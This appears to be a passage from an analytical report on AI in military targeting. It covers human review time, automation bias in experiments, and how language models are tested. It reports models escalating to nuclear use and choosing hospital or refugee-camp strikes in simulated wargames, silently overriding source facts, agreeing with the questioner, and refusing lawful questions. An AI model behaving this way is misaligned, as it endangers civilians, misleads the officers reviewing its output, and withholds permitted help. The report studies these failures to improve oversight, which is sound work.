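This arithmetic overstates the pressure on the first day, because staff review deliberate targets in advance rather than at the rate of strikes. Caine said planners had been working on this list of targets for months, and in some cases years, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. At half an hour each, one analyst working eight-hour days could check 1,000 targets in about three months. A more thorough check of four hours each would take two analysts roughly a year, which is very little labor for a country planning a war.

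Volume alone therefore can't explain why nobody rechecked the school in Minab. Forecast International argues that targeting outpaced verification, though it concedes that this is somewhat speculative. That could be true of locations staff added in the last few weeks, but it is less convincing for a building that had been wrongly described for years.

Targets reviewed early still need a second look close to the strike, when time is again limited. To give 1,000 targets a new half-hour check, a command needs ten or eleven people on duty throughout a 48-hour period, or 21 throughout a 24-hour period. A large headquarters could probably provide either number, although the same people may also be planning the attack.

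Once the war has started, a growing share of targets will probably be ones that nobody reviewed beforehand. Manson said that many targets in Iran would have been on the move or not previously chosen (Bateman and Manson). The military has not published the split between deliberate and dynamic targets, so the 340 strikes a day could mean 340 new reviews or only a few dozen.

Staff normally plan each day's air sorties on a 72-hour cycle. At 340 targets a day, about 1,000 would be in that cycle at any time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes AI as a chance to revisit this decades-old timeline. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the report, says staff could work faster while maintaining quality and human judgment. A shorter cycle wouldn't necessarily reduce the minutes of work on each target, but it would leave less time to wait for things staff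 can't hurry, such as another satellite pass or an answer from an analyst in Washington.

### What reviewers have described

The best-known account of a rushed review comes from Israel and concerns software not known to use a language model. Israel's army has used two decision support systems in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender lists people it rates as likely militants. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats both as tools for nominating targets. Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 people at one point, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

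In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

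Kahn and colleagues largely side with the army on this point. Relying on a single newspaper article, they judge in a footnote that the early reports of decisions taken in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Their explanation is also compatible with quick checks, because a commander who accepts the software's confidence level in advance leaves the officer with little to do. Vision of Humanity describes a two-step process, which could also be quick, in which an analyst decides whether something is a target and a more senior intelligence officer then confirms the strike.

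The 20-second account probably shows how at least one officer worked, but it is poor evidence of the average review time. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, about a year's work for ten analysts. Even a half-hour review would establish only who each person was. Someone would still have to check where that person was, and who was nearby, at the time of a strike.

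American accounts give less detail. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, then came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. The account describes automation bias, but it is second-hand and gives no time for each click. Accepting a potential target also comes before approving a strike, so others may have looked at the targets more closely afterwards, though it is hard to know whether they did. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned in Klare's article that approval itself "could end up just being a mere formality".

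Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge the vetting only if the military disclosed how long it spent on each decision and how many sources it used to corroborate each target. Software can record much of this, including when a reviewer opened a folder, which documents they read and when they approved it. Inspectors should ask for the full spread of times as well as the average, because an average of 14.4 minutes could come from 900 reviews that took one minute and 100 that took over two hours. Logs can also overstate review time, since an officer can leave a folder open while doing something else.

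### Keeping enough time for review

Armed forces could protect review time by adding reviewers, capping throughput, concentrating review on risky targets or refreshing old targets earlier, but each option has drawbacks. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) criticises a principle about safeguards adopted by the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect military sensors and systems. According to the UK Defence Journal's summary, the objection is that legal and ethical checks add friction and cannot make targeting faster. That seems right for a single strike, though a check that prevents a wasted missile may save time over a campaign.

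Doubling the number of reviewers doubles the time available for each target. Increasing the number on duty from ten to 21 would have allowed a half-hour check of every target struck on the first day.

*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), takes the opposite view. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited research body, believes that the alliance cannot currently handle hundreds of targets a day and wants more than ten times the capacity without more human targeteers. In the print version, it considers matching staff to the volume impractical unless machines take on much more of the work. Training is an obstacle, since the Joint Staff's school takes at most 30 students in each collateral damage class. But ten times the targets with the same staff means a tenth of the time for each, unless software takes over nine-tenths of the work.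 That might be achievable if the software mostly gathers data, as in Cukor's account, but if it also replaces the checking, the extra capacity comes from reduced verification.

The extra staff would also need access to the original reports and authority to hold a target back.

A commander could cap the number of new approvals at the available staff time divided by the minimum time for a review. With ten people on duty around the clock and a half-hour minimum, the cap would be 480 a day, which is more than the average daily number of strikes in Iran. The case for a cap is partly legal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

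The objection to a daily cap is that urgent threats can appear after it has been reached. If staff reach the cap of 480 by the afternoon and then find a launcher preparing to fire, it would be absurd to wait until midnight. A cap therefore needs an exception for urgent threats, but commanders may apply it too broadly. They may also get around the cap by counting ten buildings as one target. Limiting approvals instead of strikes would at least avoid penalising a force that had done its reviews before the war. A cap also wouldn't guarantee that reviewers used the time well.

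**Riskier targets need longer reviews.** An isolated radar needs less review than a building on a town street. With 240 staff hours for 1,000 targets, a command could spend five minutes on each of 800 low-risk targets and 52 minutes on each of the other 200. This allows long reviews where civilians are most likely to be, without adding staff hours. Software can help sort the targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that shows possible civilians near a target, including people there only briefly, and lets the targeting officer confirm or reject each detection.

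As with optional vetting, staff have to know which targets are risky, and a sorting rule based on the database's description might have put the Minab school in the five-minute group. A safer rule would use facts that don't depend on the description, such as whether the target is a building, how close it is to homes and when someone last examined it. Reviewers should also fully check a random sample of the low-risk group to show how often the sorting goes wrong.

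**Rechecking old targets earlier.** Rechecking targets in peacetime is the only one of these options that adds review time without slowing wartime strikes or requiring a surge of staff. RUSI reports that Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. Checking 10,000 sites twice a year, for half an hour each time, would take 10,000 hours a year, or the work of five to six full-time analysts.

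Much of the effort of checking targets in advance would go on places that nobody ever attacks, and intelligence agencies have other priorities. The information also starts going out of date the next day, so staff still need a short check for changes before the strike. An uncomfortable side effect is that a large bank of recently checked targets makes it easier to start a war with a thousand strikes.

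Early refresh is the strongest option for buildings, and sorting them by risk can determine which ones get a longer second review. Early refresh does almost nothing for dynamic targets, whose reviewers depend on having enough colleagues on duty and a commander willing to let some targets go.

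## Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can spend half an hour on a target and still agree with a wrong recommendation. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a strike on the invented warehouse because a language model's summary calls it a missile store. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example when it doesn't flag a clinic.

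The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would never approve a wrong target but would be useless, so a fair test has to measure both faults.

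Observers can't tell from watching reviewers at work whether they rely on the software too much or too little, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. An officer who agrees with the software 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the software may usually be right. Experimenters get around this by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. The participant usually answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer. Giving up a right answer after bad advice is a sign of automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite good advice is a sign of aversion.

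### Experiments with the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, which they said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

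People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The probability of changing after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. These figures include people who sensibly accepted good advice, so they don't measure how often AI misled people. The share of changes that were for the better is more useful. Among people who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

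Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could revise it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

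The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of initial answers were right, but only 53.8% of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were unsure of their memories, rated the robot as intelligent and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who remembers a picture poorly should give some weight to a partner who seems competent. Worryingly, though, participants treated the robot as competent without any evidence from its performance.

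### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

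Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets resisted bad advice better on both measures.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but the true rate is probably lower and could be much lower. The number of rounds used to calculate this figure roughly matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept an answer that was already right therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

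Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but certifying a targeting system could therefore make its users less likely to question it.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, involved 2,015 Israeli personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a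 decision support system. The gap was widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against the claim that officers approve whatever a machine proposes. However, it tested whether the source of a recommendation affects officers' decisions, not whether they notice a wrong recommendation. Officers could approve fewer of the machine's targets and still approve the mistaken ones. They may also be more careful in an experiment than on the hundredth target of a wartime shift.

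Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used deliberately wrong advice in an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind a vision model produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the officers' decisions.

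Correct labels didn't measurably help either, which makes this result less reassuring. In one set of clips, participants made more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, which is when a correct label should have been most useful. The researchers had warned all participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

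Other research on officers measures attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey can help predict whether officers will use a system, but an officer who reports distrusting AI may still miss an error.

### What volunteers can show about trained staff

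Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public partly by arguing that identifying an aircraft with a decision aid is a job for fairly junior personnel. The later West Point results weaken that defence, since cadets made this kind of error less than half as often as the public. The reason is unclear, because the cadets also scored higher in practice (77% against 52%), took the test three years later and had more background in AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

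AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of human-AI teams, including in healthcare, in which even experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes. Cadets also have less experience than veteran intelligence analysts, and matching wing shapes for ten seconds is very different from reading a target folder.

Another difference is that the advice in these experiments was often wrong, whereas most recommendations in a working system will probably be right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers could therefore become worse at catching the remaining errors as the software improves.

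Laboratory experiments can show which conditions make people defer more or less to a machine's recommendations, but they can't show how often reviewers using the Maven Smart System miss errors. To measure that, the military would have to test its own reviewers on realistic target folders containing known errors.

### Patriot and Aegis

Missile defence provides evidence from crews in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit an allied aircraft. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the accidents began with an error in an automated aid, and the Army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them more likely.

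Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the general who asked for a review of Patriot crew performance was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, led the Army's internal effort. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crews were formally in control, but they lacked the skill to know when to overrule the machine.

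The Navy's Aegis is also a highly automated defence system, but the Navy trains and organises its crews differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two. CSET, which published the study, concludes that organisations can use the same technologies differently because of their doctrine, training and certification, and that any of these can introduce automation bias. Crews taught to trust the automatic mode, for example, will behave differently from crews taught to question it.

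This comparison can't show how many accidents better training would prevent, because the two systems work in different places against different threats. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, and a service that trained crews only to distrust automation could cause the same kind of accident.

The lesson also applies only partly to the Maven Smart System. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. An instructor can teach a Patriot crew the specific situations in which those rules fail, but has no complete list of failures for a language model and has to teach its users the habit of checking instead.

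### How language models may affect reviewers

None of the experiments above gave military reviewers a language model's summary of intelligence containing a known error. The experiments offer some indirect evidence about three features of such summaries: fluent explanations, hidden sources and agreement with the user.

A fluent explanation can make a weak case sound well researched. In their online experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared two talkative robots with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. People reversed their answers in 67.9% and 68.9% of cases when the talkative robots disagreed with them, and in 65.1% when the plain machine did. Conversation added only a little to an already strong tendency. But the robots made short remarks, whereas a language model can write a page of argument about a specific building. The Israeli result suggests that this extra detail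 may matter, since adding detail removed people's reluctance to accept the machine's recommendation, which helps only when the recommendation is right.

Hiding the sources from reviewers is probably a bigger problem. Participants in the aircraft experiment could compare the advice with the picture and a guide, and most resisted wrong advice. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had nothing to check the advice against, and most deferred to it. The tasks and measures differ too much to attribute the whole difference to whether participants could check the advice. Still, an officer who sees only the model's paragraph about the warehouse is in much the same position as the participants in the drone simulation.

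A summary can also leave something out, in which case the reviewer has no bad advice to reject. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from classic automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives the system's recommendation too much weight. Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, so their low rate for cadets does not cover this case.

Agreement may be the hardest feature to notice. When Holbrook's robot agreed with people, they kept their answers about 98% of the time and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and gave them no information. A language model's tendency to agree with the questioner could likewise make an officer more certain without any new evidence.

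Researchers have begun to build military assistants that cite their sources. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) designed an offline assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that links its answers to passages in a technical manual. On a ten-question test about the manual, it scored eight, the same as four human analysts, and took 7.1 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5. The analysts had not yet worked with the assistant, so the pilot does not show whether people catch its mistakes.

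A more direct experiment would give qualified analysts target folders with model-written summaries, some containing a planted error. Only half the analysts could open the sources from the summary. The researchers would count the errors each group missed and the sound targets it wrongly rejected.

### A worked example of missed errors

Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. Suppose also that careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors, while reviewers who defer to the software catch 40%. These rates are invented because the real ones are not public.

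| Nominated targets | Wrong targets | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 40% | 60 |

Deference triples the number of wrong targets approved, and five times the volume multiplies it by five. Together, these changes would take a force from four wrong strikes to 60, even if the share of nominations that were wrong stayed at 2%.

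More accurate software doesn't necessarily make up for weaker review. If a new model halved the errors among 1,000 nominations from 20 to ten, but reviewers came to trust it and caught only 40% of the errors instead of 80%, six wrong targets would get through instead of four. At that catch rate, the errors would have to fall by two-thirds, to fewer than seven, to keep the number at four.

Adding a second reviewer helps a great deal if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors would reduce the four missed errors to 0.8 on average. But if three of the four come from outdated entries in the target database, and both reviewers check targets against that database, the second reviewer can catch only the remaining one, and about 3.2 errors survive on average. In Minab, repeated reviews of the school left its database entry uncorrected.

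Reviewers can also lose their independence by picking up a model's biases. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. Two officers who have used the same model for months may therefore miss the same errors, even if one of them does the second review with the software switched off.

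Anyone who reports how many errors reviewers catch should also report how many sound targets they wrongly reject. If the careful reviewers reject 5% of the 980 sound targets, they turn away 49 of them along with the 16 real errors. About three-quarters of their rejections would then be mistaken, and an impatient commander might start overruling all of them.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

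Adding another confirmation box is the easiest remedy, but probably the worst. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that stopped so often with unexplained errors that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed. During a real malfunction, one operator kept pressing it and unknowingly gave a patient several overdoses. Confirmation works only if it is rare or requires some thought.

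**Judging before seeing the advice.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or see it only when they ask. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such steps reduced overtrust. But in their own drone simulation, people had already committed to an answer before receiving the robot's, and most still abandoned it when the robot's answer differed. An officer who has recorded that a warehouse looks civilian, and then reads a summary that labels it military, should therefore have to find new evidence before changing the entry. This takes some of the time the model was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for buildings and other targets where civilians are likely to be.

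The evidence that **showing sources** helps reviewers check a model's output is stronger than the evidence that it stops them from deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. A list of 12 reports at the bottom of a summary is unlikely to help much. Linking each claim to the sentence it came from, with the date of the underlying intelligence beside it, would be more useful. The officer would see at once that the claim about missile parts rests on one report from nine years ago, although the links would not reveal any report that the search missed.

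The closest evidence on assigning someone to argue against a target comes from *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. Thirty cadets changed their answers after advice to minimise total deaths. After opposing advice to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

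An opposing argument can undo the effect of earlier advice. But the dilemma had no correct answer, so the study can't show that hearing an opposing argument improves accuracy, and the cadets may have followed whichever argument came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. For a target, this would mean putting the case for and against it on one page. The person writing the case against also needs evidence from outside the target folder.

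**Training with known errors** would let reviewers practise on folders with mistakes planted by instructors, such as a wrong date or a missing report, and then learn which ones they had missed. Patriot shows what can happen without adequate training, and the cadets' results are consistent with training being helpful. The Australian experiment suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute, because trainees may then ignore good advice as well. The exercises should therefore include plenty of correct recommendations and score trainees both on the errors they miss and on the correct recommendations they reject.

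CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. An examination with planted errors would at least measure how often reviewers miss them, a figure that is currently lacking. It should use the same workload as a real shift, since an officer who finds nine errors out of ten in a quiet classroom may find far fewer after eight hours of approving targets that were almost all correct.

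## Testing the language model

The language model's error rate partly determines how many wrong recommendations reach a reviewer. Testers can measure that rate before the model handles a real target by giving it invented or historical target folders for which they already know the right answer. One overall accuracy score isn't enough, because an accurate summary can still be incomplete.

### What to measure

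Testers need to count both invented facts and omissions, because a model could avoid omissions by copying out every report, or probably avoid inventions by writing a single cautious sentence, and neither output would be much use. To find omissions, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model list the factual claims in an article, then checks whether the summary supports each one. Checking the summary's claims against the source finds inventions.

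Suppose the four reports on the invented warehouse contain 20 relevant facts. The model's summary makes ten claims, one of which appears in no report, and leaves out five of the 20 facts. Its invented-fact rate is 10% and its omission rate is 25%. Neither figure shows whether the missing facts were about the road or the charity, so before the test, analysts should mark the facts that could change the decision and then score those separately. They should also write the list of facts themselves, because models identify claims differently. In the *Red Teaming* work, GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14.

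When summarising, a model can also replace what the source says with what it learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines this in 22 language model versions from eight families, and attributes it to alignment training, the later stage meant to make a model helpful and safe. Some outputs summarise part of the text and then add the model's own correction. If a new report says that a well-known arms factory has closed, a model might write that it is still open, without telling the reader about the change. This would repeat the problem of the outdated target database, and checking the summary against that database would seem to confirm the mistake.

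Testers need to check whether each cited report exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. One system reviewed in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cited its sources accurately 96% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 39% of target folders with 12 citations will contain at least one bad citation. The survey also found that no paper had measured whether people made better decisions with the help of such tools.

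**Consistency** means giving the same answer when the facts are the same. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a mission report well, but gave a different list of military uses when they repeated the conversation on another day.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured consistency on a much larger scale. They asked eight models to choose between options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, models chose the same option in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

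Part of this variation comes from the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Jensen and colleagues set it fairly high. A lower setting would probably make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

**Calibration** means that stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model labels 100 statements "90% likely", about 90 of them should be true. A reviewer can use a well-calibrated model's confidence levels to decide what to check first, but not if the model expresses the same confidence in every statement.

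Tests can also measure whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, does this with questions that models answer from memory. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions, so a low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy.

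Language models have quickly become better at recalling facts. Fable 5.2's accuracy implies a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of at least 58 out of 100. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on an earlier version of the test, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But a model that recalls facts well may still summarise a folder badly.

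The last measure is how well the model stays within legal limits. It also counts wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss a hospital near a target can't warn anyone about it. The importance of each measure depends on the model's role.

| Role | Failures that matter most | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and summarising | Omissions, invented facts, bad citations | Compare the summary with key facts that analysts listed beforehand |
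| Answering questions | Agreement with the questioner | Ask the same question with opposite assumptions |
| Finding patterns | False patterns, overconfidence | Include data that contain no pattern |
| Ranking nominated targets | Inconsistency, neglect of the commander's priorities | Reorder and reword the same list |
| Proposing courses of action | Unworkable or unlawful plans, missing options | Have planners and lawyers score plans without knowing who wrote them |
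| Drafting the case for a strike | One-sidedness, unsupported claims | Include folders where the right answer is not to strike |

### Simulated crises

Most public research has tested how models behave when they command imaginary countries, rather than how well they summarize. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in wargames escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models in Rivera's games, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the design.

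*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether simple changes reduce escalation. It used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to make the test hard. The model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

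Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that settings and instructions matter a great deal. But they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that did almost nothing would have scored well. And if fewer than 50 words of instruction can halve escalation, omitting or changing them may undo the improvement.

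Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) shifts the focus from escalation to the choice of targets. He ran 30 simulated air conflicts with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each conflict, one model played six countries, and each country chose three actions a turn for 14 turns. Of the 30 possible actions, 15 were strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

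| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of LLaMA's choices and 0.4% of Gemini's, compared with about 17% for random choice. The models mostly avoided these targets, but a commander would not accept an adviser who proposed bombing a hospital even once in a few hundred suggestions.

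Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with one question at a time would miss this kind of drift, which matters because an officer may use an assistant for a whole shift. Drinkall warns that offering so many strikes may have made the models more likely to choose them. He also has no results from people playing the same game, so it isn't clear whether officers would have done better.

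Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear-crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. The models' options included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The games had winners and losers, which may have discouraged concessions. Still, a similar gap would be easy to overlook in a list of courses of action for a target, because every option might be workable even if the list left out waiting.

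### Knowing the law and applying it

Models do well when a question sets out the legal issue for them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models scored about 95% and the worst 81%, while guessing would score 33%. A few models refused some lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. The paper counts these refusals as a separate kind of failure.

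One question states that an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what the law requires. In a real target folder, the harder task is noticing that civilians are present, so a model could score 100% on this test and still summarise the Minab school as a barracks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that task in *WARBENCH*. They adapted 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at 31% to 38.5% of these points, and they often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. According to Li and colleagues, models broke the law mainly because they failed to identify that a limit applied.

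Higher refusal rates did not correspond to better compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude 8.1%. Refusals also varied by region. All three leading models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. Having models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, a useful gain that still left many violations.

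Language models also did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. Two of the three judges were GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so both scored their own answers as well as those of other models. In a check of 27 scenarios, each disagreed with human experts on two, or about 7%. This disagreement rate is close to Claude's reported violation rate of 8%, so Claude's score of 92% is approximate. The gap between large and small models is too wide for judging errors to explain.

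The leading models in the study date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones, which may well comply with legal limits more often. Testing the newer models' compliance in military scenarios would still be useful, because even a 99% rate would mean violating one in every 100 legal limits.

### Plans made by software and by people

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies and military staff drew up plans for the same problems. The published accounts don't separate language models from other planning software, so the results apply only loosely to language models.

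In the second experiment, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster. But a general involved in the project said not all the software's plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the general expected later versions to do better.

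The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It also reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be unusable. Nobody can read 300 plans for one problem, so software would have to select a few, and testers would need to check that selection as well as the plans.

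The software did best in the third experiment, in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and that the tool took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This result counts against the assumption that a human planner is always the safer choice.

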